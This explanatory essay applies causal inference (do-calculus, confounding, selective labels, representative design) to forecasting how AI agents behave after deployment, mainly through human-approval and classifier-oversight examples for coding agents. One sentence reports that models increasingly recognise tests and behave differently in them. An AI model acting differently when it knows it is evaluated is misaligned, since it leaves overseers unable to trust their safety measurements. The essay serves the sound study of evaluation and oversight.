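# Predicting deployed AI behaviour from pre-deployment evaluations under changed conditions

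## What is being predicted, and why is it a causal question?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside body runs on an AI system before its release. It consists of the inputs the system receives, the environment it works in and a rule for scoring what it does. In τ-bench Retail, for instance, a customer-support agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) deals with simulated customers, looks up their accounts and manages their orders. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench Retail to illustrate how a benchmark, a standard test that many groups can run in the same form, fixes the tasks, tools, instructions and scoring in advance.

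Deployment begins when real users or staff start using an AI system and its actions have real consequences. Most developers now test their systems before that point. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes such evaluations as common and valuable, but adds that evaluators mostly run them in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use.

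*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, says developers test models both to stress-test them in situations that ordinary traffic would hardly ever produce and to learn which unwanted behaviours will appear after release, and how often. These goals need different evidence. A stress test can show that a coding agent is capable of deleting a customer's database, but not whether this will happen once in a hundred sessions or once in ten million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) similarly says that a laboratory has to understand how a model is likely to behave in use as well as what it can do. Williams and colleagues state their forecasts as rates per 100,000 turns of conversation.

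Such a rate depends on the model and on choices the developer has yet to make, such as which tools the agent may use, who gets access and whether a human must approve its actions. The developer therefore needs a forecast for each option and, above all, an estimate of how much the rate would differ between options.

Anthropic, another AI company, faced such a choice in 2026 with its coding agent Claude Code. By default the agent had asked the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most subscription plans would run in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks actions and blocks dangerous ones. To decide well, the company had to know how changing the default would affect the rate of harmful actions, which is a causal question.

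### What changes between test and deployment

Results on pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) calls the "evaluation gap". The gap has several sources, which matter for prediction in different ways. Here, a condition is any feature of the situation that can affect behaviour.

The most familiar source is the mix of tasks. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of cases differs between the old setting and the new one. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study this problem together with selective labels, where past decisions determined which cases have known outcomes. The same problem arises when a human must approve an agent's actions, because if the reviewer blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have done damage. *How Could AI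 Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the relationship between inputs and correct answers can also change, even when the inputs themselves do not.

The mix of tasks can change quickly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of how people use Claude Code and Anthropic's API, reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Over roughly the same weeks, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work became somewhat shorter. Anthropic guesses that new users brought more varied work and that people returning from holiday switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at their jobs, but it could not separate these causes.

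The environment also changes. People use applications that add instructions, tools and filters to a model, whereas much evaluation research has examined the model alone, as Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) observes. Even a modest change in set-up can affect the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether the model picks from multiple-choice answers or responds freely, and that a score in one format does not indicate how large the difference will be. This compares two tests, so it does not estimate the gap between test and deployment, but it does show how much a result can depend on a condition that an evaluator might choose for convenience.

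Oversight is also a condition, and in real use it varies with the task and the user. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of the tool calls (single uses of a tool by the agent) that belonged to the simplest tasks, but in 67% of those that belonged to highly complex ones. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. However, a Claude model classified human involvement and sometimes recorded a human where there was none. The product also started new users on manual approval, so part of the trend may be people changing a setting they never wanted. Still, a test in which the evaluator switches approval on, or off, for every task removes the dependence of oversight on the task.

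Deployed behaviour also depends on how users react. In a conversation, the next input depends on the model's last response, the interface and the user's workflow, which is why *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that past conversations alone cannot determine what future users will type. People also decide what to do with a system's output. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations, and even an accurate tool cannot help jobseekers whose caseworkers ignore it. Liu and colleagues conclude that deploying a predictive system amounts to a change of policy, which evaluators should judge by its effect on decisions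 and outcomes.

Finally, the model itself may change. The conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed came from four successive OpenAI deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, so a test result could be out of date within months. A model can also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as increasingly common. And most AI systems respond partly at random, so the same model can act differently on the same input, and even a perfect copy of deployment would give a rate with a margin of error.

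None of these differences proves that a test result is wrong. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says, what matters is which features changed and whether the behaviour in question depends on them. Evaluators of automated driving already apply this idea by tying each result to an "operational design domain", a specified range of places, roads, weather and traffic. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every AI evaluation likewise treat its conditions as part of the claim. This is sound advice, but it only helps specify where a result holds. A developer who wants to go beyond the tested conditions also needs to know how the conditions affect one another and the behaviour.

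### Seeing a condition and setting it

A high reading on a boiler's pressure gauge is evidence that the pressure is high, but pushing the needle up by hand doesn't change the pressure. The introductory essay *ML beyond Curve Fitting* uses this example to separate two quantities that ordinary language often doesn't distinguish. The first, P(y | x), is the probability of an outcome y among cases in which a condition happens to have the value x. The second, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if somebody sets the condition to x. For the gauge, P(pressure | reading) depends heavily on the reading, while P(pressure | do(reading)) is the same for every reading.

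The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues) explains his "ladder of causation", which has separate rungs for seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what we observe without intervening, doing covers the results of actions, and imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Predicting the effect of a release decision belongs on the second rung, doing.

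Anthropic published evidence from both observation and intervention when it changed Claude Code's default. For the observational evidence, it used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. But at that time, before the default changed, users had to opt in to auto mode. If people kept manual approval for their most delicate work, the two groups would differ in harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

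For the second, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Because the experimenters set the condition, a difference in the work cannot explain the result. But the experiment was less realistic, because the testers were not guarding their own code and knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. A developer at work might be more or less careful.

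Pearl's framework makes the difference between the two kinds of evidence exact. A structural causal model, as Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines it, has four parts:

- background variables U, which stand for influences from outside the model;
- the variables V that the model is meant to explain;
- for each variable in V, a function that fixes its value from its direct causes, which may lie in either group;
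- a probability distribution over U, which supplies the element of chance.

The causal diagram is a drawing of the same model, with an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

An intervention, do(x), replaces the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other function alone. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model. In the gauge example, intervening on the needle removes the equation by which pressure moves it. The equation for the pressure does not include the needle's position, so the pressure does not change.

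Setting a condition by hand in an evaluation is an intervention in this sense, because the evaluator chooses a value that other causes would have determined in deployment.

### The approval example

In an invented example, a coding agent receives two types of task, ordinary and risky. In each session, human approval is either on or off, and the agent either takes an unsafe action or does not. The rates of unsafe action are as follows.

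| Type of task | Approval off | Approval on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% of sessions | 1% of sessions |
| Risky | 20% of sessions | 10% of sessions |

We assume that approval halves the rate for both types of task, to keep the arithmetic easy. This is generous, given that Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

The diagram has three arrows. One runs from task type to approval, because people supervise some kinds of work more closely than others. One runs from task type to unsafe action, because risky tasks offer more ways to do harm. The last runs from approval to unsafe action and stands for the effect the developer cares about. Task type is thus a confounder of approval and unsafe action. With T for task type, A for approval and Y for unsafe action, the equations are

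T = f₁(U₁)
A = f₂(T, U₂)
Y = f₃(T, A, U₃)

where U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent, so that the model contains no other confounder. Setting approval to "on" replaces the second equation with A = on and thereby removes the arrow from task type to approval. The other two equations stay as they were.

Seeing and setting now come apart in the formulas. Writing t for a type of task and Σ for the sum over both types:

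P(Y | A = on) = Σ P(Y | A = on, t) × P(t | A = on)

P(Y | do(A = on)) = Σ P(Y | A = on, t) × P(t)

Both lines average the same two numbers from the right-hand column of the table, 1% and 10%, but the first weights them by the share of risky tasks among sessions that happened to have approval, and the second by the share among all sessions. If people switch approval on more readily for risky work, the 10% gets more weight in the first average than in the second. If they supervise demanding work less, as the Claude users in Anthropic's data did, the 10% may get less weight in the first.

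The developer of this agent can ask three questions. The first is what the logs show when users or their employers decided where approval was on. The second is what a test shows when the evaluator sets the approval and also picks the tasks. The third is what would happen under a new approval rule, such as one that requires approval for every risky task and no others. Such a rule replaces the second equation with a new one, while the tasks keep arriving in the same proportions as in real use. All three answers depend on the same four rates in the table, but they can differ because the logs, the test and the new rule each combine tasks with approval differently.

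## Why can correlations in the data mislead about a deployment decision?

Suppose the company behind the invented coding agent has logs of 1,000 ordinary sessions and 1,000 risky ones. Users chose whether to turn on approval for the agent's actions, and did so in 100 of the ordinary sessions and 900 of the risky ones. Applying the rates of unsafe action from the earlier table gives the following results.

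| Type of task | Unsafe actions, approval off | Unsafe actions, approval on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18 of 900 sessions (2%) | 1 of 100 sessions (1%) |
| Risky | 20 of 100 sessions (20%) | 90 of 900 sessions (10%) |
| All | 38 of 1,000 sessions (3.8%) | 91 of 1,000 sessions (9.1%) |

In the bottom row, unsafe actions are more than twice as common with approval as without it, yet approval halves the rate for each type of task. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, arises because 90% of the sessions with approval involved risky work, compared with 10% of the sessions without.

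A manager who relied on the bottom row might abolish approval and expect a rate of 3.8% everywhere, which would reduce unsafe actions in 2,000 sessions from the present 129 to 76. The number would actually rise to 220, with 200 coming from risky tasks.

Operational data on self-driving cars have a similar weakness. Companies that test such cars in California have had to report every "disengagement", in which the automated system hands over control or a human driver takes it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* points out that developers choose different vehicles, routes and environments, so a disengagement rate reflects the driving conditions as well as the system. A company that tests on crowded city streets could report more disengagements than a competitor that tests worse software on emptier roads.

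### The adjustment formula

The causal model of the approval example shows how to correct the comparison. The probability of any combination of task type t, approval setting a and outcome y is a product of three factors:

P(t, a, y) = P(t) × P(a | t) × P(y | a, t)

The middle factor describes users' habits, meaning how often they switch approval on for each type of task. If the company sets approval itself, those habits no longer matter and the factor drops out:

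P(t, y | do(a)) = P(t) × P(y | a, t)

Pearl (2014) calls this a truncated product. Adding up over the types of task gives the earlier formula for the effect of setting approval. In general notation, with x for the condition and z for the confounder, it is known as the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), where the sum runs over all values of z

Half of all tasks are risky, so the formula gives:

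- approval always off: 2% × 0.5 + 20% × 0.5 = 11%
- approval always on: 1% × 0.5 + 10% × 0.5 = 5.5%

The formula also covers rules that treat tasks differently. If the company required approval for every risky task and no others, the rate would be 2% × 0.5 + 10% × 0.5 = 6%. Users would approve actions in 1,000 of the 2,000 sessions, the same number as now, but unsafe actions would fall from 129 to 120. Requiring approval for ordinary tasks too would double the number of sessions users have to review and prevent only ten more unsafe actions.

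### What adjustment needs

The formula is valid only for some choices of z. The usual test is the "back-door criterion", which Javidian and Valtorta give as the requirement for the formula in *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria*. The variables in z must block every path in the causal diagram that connects the condition to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the condition, and the condition must not affect any of them. In the approval example, the only such path runs through task type, so adjusting for task type is enough.

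This requires analysts to have measured the confounders. Suppose instead that careful users both switch approval on and write clearer instructions, and that the instructions make the agent safer but approval has no effect. The logs could still contain the same numbers as the table, because the sessions with approval would be the sessions with clearer instructions. But the rate would stay at its present 6.45% whether approval was made compulsory or abolished, while the formula predicts 5.5% if it is compulsory and 11% if it is abolished.

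Nothing in the table distinguishes these two cases. Liu and colleagues note more generally that analysts cannot tell from observational data alone whether an unmeasured confounder exists, so they have to rely on knowledge of the field or on additional information. In their example, a judge is influenced by a defendant's demeanour, which no court record contains. Analysts can at least carry out a sensitivity analysis, in which they assume a maximum strength for the hidden confounder and work out the range of effects that remains possible.

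Adjustment also needs positivity, which means that the logs must include sessions with and without approval for each kind of work. If employers had insisted on approval for all risky work, the logs would contain no risky sessions without approval, and nobody could use them to estimate the 20% that the formula requires. Even when such sessions exist, there may be too few for a precise estimate. The logs here contain only 100, so the estimate of 11% has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. The raw figure of 3.8% has a margin of about one point, so it can look like the better estimate even though it estimates the wrong quantity.

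Automated oversight can remove all of the necessary variation. If software decides from a task's recorded features whether to consult a human, tasks with the same features always get the same treatment. Liu and colleagues describe a partial solution for systems that act once a risk score passes a threshold. Analysts can compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it, which should be alike in other respects. This method, called regression discontinuity, estimates the effect only for cases near the threshold. Developers would learn little from it about the most dangerous tasks, which may be the ones that worry them most.

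### Adjusting for a consequence

Adjusting for everything in the logs can hide the effect of a deployment decision. If approval works by making the agent delete fewer files, an analyst who compares sessions with equal numbers of deletions will miss the improvement. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) call this overcontrol bias in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*.

Adjusting for a consequence can also create a correlation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether approval is on in each of 2,000 new sessions, and each group of 1,000 contains 500 ordinary and 500 risky tasks. Unsafe actions occur in 110 sessions without approval and 55 with it. There is no confounding, so comparing the two groups directly gives the right answer.

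Suppose a monitor flags a session if the task is risky or if the agent acts without approval. It flags all 1,000 sessions without approval, but only the 500 risky ones with it. An analyst who studies only flagged sessions finds unsafe actions in 110 of 1,000 (11%) without approval and in 50 of 500 (10%) with it. Approval still halves the rate of unsafe actions, but it seems almost useless in this comparison because the flagged sessions with approval all involve risky tasks, while those without it also include tasks that aren't risky.

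The same explanation may apply to a finding that epidemiologists have debated for years. Babies of mothers who smoke have a higher risk of death than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight the relationship is reversed. As Cinelli and colleagues explain, if a low-weight baby's mother does not smoke, something else must have caused the low weight, such as malnutrition, and that cause may itself raise the risk of death.

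Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in Claude Code using observational data from only those sessions that its safety systems had flagged. If the mode affected which sessions were flagged, the comparison could have selection bias in addition to any confounding.

Adjusting only for things that were already fixed when the condition was set is a common rule of thumb that avoids the errors above, but Cinelli and colleagues show that it can still introduce bias. Suppose cautious managers tend to label their code "critical" and tell staff to switch approval on, while fragile code tends to get the same label and lead to more unsafe actions. If the label itself affects neither approval nor safety, and nothing else confounds the two, the unadjusted comparison is correct. Adjusting for the label would bias it, because among projects with the label, those without a cautious manager are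 more likely to have fragile code. Analysts therefore need a causal diagram to decide what to adjust for, and must defend its arrows with knowledge from outside the data.

### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Every session in the approval logs has a recorded outcome, but in many other datasets a past decision determined whether anyone would learn the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this problem. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them. Judges try to release the people they consider safe, so the released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

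The same thing happens in lending, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Research cited by Liu and colleagues found that tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair the algorithms were for all applicants.

Such data can still answer some questions about a different rule. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. The company could easily evaluate the algorithm where it was stricter than the human loan officers, because there were repayment records for the loans the algorithm would have refused. There were no such records where the algorithm was more lenient, because the officers had not made those loans.

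Suppose a company's coding agent proposes 1,000 commands. Human reviewers block 200 and allow 800, of which 16 cause damage. The company wants to replace the reviewers with a classifier and runs it on the same commands. The classifier would allow 700 of the 800 commands that the reviewers allowed, including 7 of the 16 that caused damage, and 100 of the 200 that they blocked.

If none of those 100 commands is harmful, the classifier lets through 7 harmful commands, fewer than half as many as the reviewers. If all of them are harmful, it lets through 107. We can't tell from the data whether the classifier is better or worse than the reviewers, and logs of a million more commands from the same reviewers wouldn't change that. A stricter classifier that allowed only the 700 would let through exactly 7 harmful commands, because the outcome of every command it allowed is on record.

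The width of this range, 100 in 1,000, is the share of cases that the humans refused and the new rule would accept. D'Amour also gives a version that counts harmless cases wrongly refused. If wrongly refusing a case is l times as bad as wrongly accepting one, the range for the difference in total loss between the two systems has a width of (1 + l) times that share.

These calculations assume that a command has the same effect whether a human or a classifier allowed it. This may be false for coding agents, because a human who allows a command might also watch the result and quickly undo any damage, which a classifier would not do.

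There are several ways to narrow the range:

- **Use differences between decision-makers.** Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction. Suppose commands reach reviewers at random, and the most lenient reviewer allows 900 in 1,000 while a stricter one allows 700. The analyst starts with the lenient reviewer's 900, whose outcomes are on record, and removes the 200 that the classifier rates most dangerous. The analyst then compares the harm from the remaining 700 with the harm from the strict reviewer's 700. This works even if reviewers relied on information that nobody recorded, but it cannot assess a classifier more lenient than the most lenient reviewer.
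- **Assume that the records are complete enough.** *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, it is a matter of chance which outcomes are missing. It also requires a form of positivity. Where decision-makers may have known more than the records contain, the paper derives only ranges, and then only for particular measures of error.
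- **Ask experts about the missing cases.** *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with forecasts of neurological recovery, where some patients' outcomes are never observed. It applies standard accuracy measures to the certain cases and uses expert judgement for the uncertain ones, while accepting that the experts are making imperfect guesses. For software there is sometimes a better option, which is to run the blocked command in a disposable copy of the system.

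Researchers can also change how the data are generated. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, proposes giving AI recommendations to human decision-makers in randomly chosen cases. The humans still decide, so some outcomes remain hidden, but the difference in decision quality with and without AI can be calculated exactly.

In the lending example, the number of good applicants whom the officers wrongly refused equals the total number of good applicants minus the number who got a loan and repaid. Nobody knows that total, but chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, so the expected total is the same in both groups and cancels out when one group's errors are subtracted from the other's. This is not enough for a comparison with an AI that would decide alone, because the officers refused some applicants whom the AI would accept, and nobody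 knows whether those applicants would have repaid. D'Amour explains that the experiment narrows the range of possible answers for that comparison but cannot reduce it to a single number.

### When a prediction becomes a policy

Even an accurate prediction can mislead about a decision. A statistical model fitted to the logs to predict unsafe actions from the approval setting alone would predict a rate of 9.1% for sessions with approval. If a developer tested the model on logs held back from fitting, the prediction would be right, because the same users with the same habits produced both sets of logs. But if the company then made approval compulsory, the rate would be 5.5%.

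Liu and colleagues argue similarly that deploying a predictive system amounts to a change of policy. The data used to build a tool for judges or caseworkers reflect earlier decisions, which people made without it. Using the tool changes how people decide, and so changes the process that produced the data. Accuracy on past data therefore does not measure the tool's effect; that requires comparing outcomes with and without the tool.

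Liu and colleagues discuss a US programme that predicts how long unemployed people will keep claiming benefits and sends those with the longest predicted spells to compulsory employment services. The version they discuss predicted better than earlier models in other states, but the length of the predicted spell was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. They also cite an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect on student success. However, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues add that even a weak predictor could improve outcomes, for example by making decisions more consistent.

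Some forecasts do not need a causal model. In an example that Liu and colleagues borrow, a person deciding whether to take an umbrella only has to predict rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather and its benefit is obvious. By contrast, a physician considering a drug has to know how the drug will change the patient's condition. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) makes the same distinction between outcomes that depend on the decision and those that do not.

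If the approval setting doesn't influence what people ask the coding agent to do, then the number of risky tasks next month, like the rain, doesn't depend on the company's decision. The company can forecast this number from past usage and hire reviewers accordingly. If it plans no changes and expects tasks and habits to stay the same, it can also use the overall rate of unsafe actions in the logs, 6.45%, as its forecast.

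Prediction may be enough even for choosing whom or what to target, if the benefit of the intervention is already clear. Liu and colleagues mention a project in Los Angeles that uses public-service records to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them cash. If the money is extremely effective for everyone who receives it, the remaining problem is finding the people at risk. In the invented example, approval prevents unsafe actions in 10% of risky sessions but only 1% of ordinary ones, so a company with few reviewers could assign them to the riskiest tasks without estimating the effect for each type. This helps because effects are much harder to estimate than risks.

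A decision about whether to remove approval depends on the risk without it, which may differ greatly from the average in the logs. Suppose approval prevented every unsafe action in risky tasks, while users kept the same habits. The logs would then contain 20 unsafe actions in 1,000 risky sessions, all from the 100 sessions without approval, and 19 in 1,000 ordinary sessions. At 2.0% and 1.9%, the two types of task would look almost equally safe. If a company therefore stopped requiring approval for risky tasks, the rate of unsafe actions in those tasks would rise to 20%.

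## Why can conditions set by hand fail to mirror the deployed system?

A developer who distrusts its coding agent's logs can instead run a test, flipping a coin in each session to decide whether a human must approve the agent's actions. If half of the tasks are risky, the test will give the correct rates of unsafe action, 11% without approval and 5.5% with it, apart from sampling error.

These rates hold for the tasks, the reviewers and the agent in the test. If the product differs from the test in a way that matters, the forecast will be wrong, and running more test sessions will make it more precise without correcting the error.

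### Cutting a condition off from its causes

In the product, users decide about approval, and they turn it on mainly for risky work. The coin removes that arrow from the causal diagram:

- In use: task type → approval → unsafe action, and task type → unsafe action
- In the test: coin → approval → unsafe action, and task type → unsafe action

Across all the test sessions, the rate of unsafe actions is 8.25%, halfway between 11% without approval and 5.5% with it. In the product the rate is 6.45%, because users choose approval where it prevents the most harm. For the same reason, the test underestimates the effect of the present approvals. Averaged over all tasks, approval lowers the rate by 5.5 percentage points. But removing approval from the sessions where users now choose it would raise the rate in those sessions by 9.1 points, from 9.1% to 18.2%, because nine in ten of them involve risky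 work.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik objected to this feature of laboratory experiments in the 1940s, and *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) calls it "artificial untying". In one of the book's examples, people judged soldiers' traits from photographs. The experimenter asked all the soldiers to wear the same clothing and adopt the same posture, so that neither could influence the judges. But dress and posture very likely go together with personality outside the laboratory, so the experiment removed clues that people may normally use.

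An intervention can change a variable without fully determining it. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish "structural" interventions, which alone determine a variable and so stop its usual causes from affecting it, from "parametric" ones, which change how the variable responds to those causes but let them keep affecting it. Assigning people an income at random would be structural. Giving everybody an extra $10,000 a year would be parametric, since income would still depend on education and family background.

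Many deployment decisions are parametric. When a company changes a default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, users behave differently, but their choices still depend on the task as long as they can override the default. Suppose the invented product starts recommending approval, and half of the sessions that would have run without approval now have it. Approval rises from 10% to 55% of ordinary sessions, from 90% to 95% of risky ones, and from 50% to 75% overall.

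This 25-point rise lowers the rate of unsafe actions by about half a point, from 6.45% to 6.0%, because nine in ten of the new approvals go to ordinary tasks, where they prevent little. A developer who multiplies the rise by the average benefit in the test, 5.5 points, expects a fall of about 1.4 points, to 5.1%. That can't be right, because even compulsory approval for everyone would only bring the rate down to 5.5%.

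The test results are enough to make the correct forecast if the developer separates the two types of task and knows how users choose. But flipping more coins won't show how users choose. As Eberhardt and Scheines point out, a structural intervention on a variable, such as setting it by coin flip, removes the information about what normally causes it.

### Unusual combinations and missing ones

Evaluators often vary several conditions at once. For example, two types of task, approval required or not, three levels of access to a company's systems, and novice or expert users make 24 combinations, and a balanced test runs each the same number of times. Real companies don't grant access so evenly. A bank would rarely give a novice full, unsupervised control of its live database, but the test gives that case as many runs as any other.

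- In use: employer's policy → access, approval and choice of user
- In the test: evaluator's plan → each of these separately, with nothing else connecting them

Political scientists have measured how much this can matter. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented profiles, such as two election candidates, whose attributes the researcher picks at random. The researcher then estimates the effect of one attribute, such as gender, averaged over the others. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai explain in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that this average depends on how often each combination of the other attributes appears. They reviewed articles in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% of those using the method gave every combination the same weight.

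One of the experiments they reanalysed, by Ono and Burden, asked 1,583 Americans to choose one candidate from each of ten pairs, with each candidate described by 13 attributes. Being a woman seemed to make almost no difference in elections to Congress (−0.09 percentage points, 95% interval −1.71 to 1.48). But two-thirds of the invented Republicans were pro-choice or neutral on abortion. Among 296 real Republican legislators, one could be classed as pro-choice and two as neutral.

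When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, they found that Republican women were at a disadvantage and Democratic women at an advantage. The new weights changed little for presidential candidates, because the effect of gender hardly depended on their other attributes.

This follows from the arithmetic of averages. Let z stand for a combination of the other conditions, e(z) for the effect of the condition of interest in that combination, and P(z) for the combination's share of all cases. Then:

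average effect = Σ e(z) × P(z)

effect in use − effect in test = Σ e(z) × [P_use(z) − P_test(z)]

The difference is zero if the two mixes are the same. It is also zero if e(z) is the same for every combination, because the shares add up to 1 in both settings. So a large error requires both an unrealistic mix and an effect that varies across combinations.

In the invented example, the effect of approval varies from 1 percentage point for ordinary tasks to 10 for risky ones. For a customer with only one risky task in twenty, approval would lower the rate by 1.45 points, about a quarter of the 5.5-point reduction in the test. A developer who knows the customer's mix of tasks can reweight the results to match. But reweighting can't show what the agent would do with access to a live database if it never had that access in testing.

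### Manipulations that change more than their name says

To switch approval on, an evaluator might add a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that a human will review every command. The session now differs in two ways, because there is a reviewer and the agent has read about the reviewer:

- Intended: evaluator's switch → human review → unsafe action
- Actual: the same path, plus evaluator's switch → notice in the instructions → unsafe action

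Suppose the notice alone makes the agent refrain from one in six of its unsafe actions, and the reviewers stop 40% of the rest. Together they reduce the rate from 11% to 5.5%, as before. But if the product shows the approval request to the user without telling the agent, the rate will be 6.6%.

Causal theorists call a manipulation like this a "fat-hand" intervention, as if the experimenter's hand were too big to move one thing at a time. The definitions in Eberhardt and Scheines's paper exclude it because they require an intervention to act directly only on its target. Eberhardt and Scheines acknowledge in a footnote that such interventions exist and that the paper's results do not hold for them in general.

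Anthropic's experiment with paid testers may have changed more than it was meant to, because the testers were not protecting their own code and so had less at stake. This affects only the human side of the comparison with auto mode, since a person might block different commands depending on who owns the code, but a classifier would not. The testers' catch rate therefore reflects both manual approval and low stakes.

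Brunswik calls the underlying problem "artificial tying" and illustrates it with a classic eyesight test. People compare the lengths of two halves of a bar, both at the same distance from the eye. The longer half therefore also makes the longer image on the retina, so the experimenter can't tell whether people are responding to the object or to the image. Placing two lines at different distances separates these explanations. For the coding agent, the equivalent is to run four versions of the test, one for each combination of notice or no notice and reviewer or no reviewer.

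Sometimes the condition itself is too vague. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who want to know how total cholesterol affects heart disease, without realising that there are two kinds. In the example, LDL cholesterol promotes the disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Total cholesterol is "medium" when one is high and the other low:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
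|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

With the frequencies Spirtes and Scheines assume, 48% of the population has heart disease. A drug that brings everyone's total cholesterol to medium could reduce this to 10% or increase it to 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol it raises. A randomised trial would yield one of these numbers, but it would not show that a different drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could produce the other. This ambiguity is harmless only if every way of reaching the same total leads to the same risk.

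"Human oversight" can mean that someone approves each command, reads a summary afterwards or has the right to interrupt. Two laboratories could each randomise "oversight" and get opposite results, each correct for the kind of oversight it tested. An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by reporting exactly what the agent saw and what the human could do.

### Mechanisms that a small test leaves out

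Suppose the company has a team of its own reviewers approve requests. In a test with 200 sessions, they have time to read every request, and they stop half of the unsafe actions. When the company extends the rule to all 2,000 sessions, the team can read only 800 requests properly and approves the rest without a proper check. It still stops half of the unsafe actions in the sessions it reads, but that is only a fifth of all unsafe actions, so the rate of unsafe actions falls from 11% to 8.8% rather than to 5.5%.

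- In the test: approval → human review → unsafe action
- In use: the same path, plus approval across all sessions → length of the queue → quality of each review → unsafe action

The queue can also change which rule is best. If only risky tasks need approval, the team receives 1,000 requests and reads 800 of them properly.

| Rule | Unsafe actions in 2,000 sessions, as forecast from the small test | With the queue |
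|---|---|---|
| No approval | 220 (11%) | 220 (11%) |
| Approval for risky tasks only | 120 (6%) | 140 (7%) |
| Approval for every task | 110 (5.5%) | 176 (8.8%) |

In the small test, requiring approval for every task looks best. But with the queue, that rule leads to 36 more unsafe actions than requiring approval only for risky tasks, because the reviewers spend half their time on ordinary work.

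Randomising which sessions need approval does not reveal the effect of a long queue. The queue was short throughout the test, so it could not cause any difference between sessions with approval and sessions without. Deployed sessions compete for the same reviewers, so what happens in one depends on the rule for all the others as well as its own. Evaluators can still study a queue by hand, for instance by giving some reviewers 50 requests a day and others 500, but they have to suspect beforehand that a queue will form, which is the difficult part.

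### When the agent or the people adapt

A test measures how today's agent reacts to a new condition. But the developer may later retrain the agent on sessions in which that condition was normal, or use its instructions to tell it about the change, and it may then react differently.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to represent this. Its "causal games" are causal diagrams in which some variables are decisions by agents with their own goals. A second layer of the diagram contains the rule each agent follows, with arrows into it from whatever the agent takes into account when choosing that rule. An intervention is "post-policy" if the agents have already settled on their rules and can't change them in response. It is "pre-policy" if the agents know about it when they choose their rules.

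The running example is a job market in which half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy. Getting a job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 for a hard-working person and 2 for a lazy one. An automated hiring system has data on whether applicants have a degree but not on whether they are hard-working. In one equilibrium, everyone goes to university, and the system can reject anyone without a degree.

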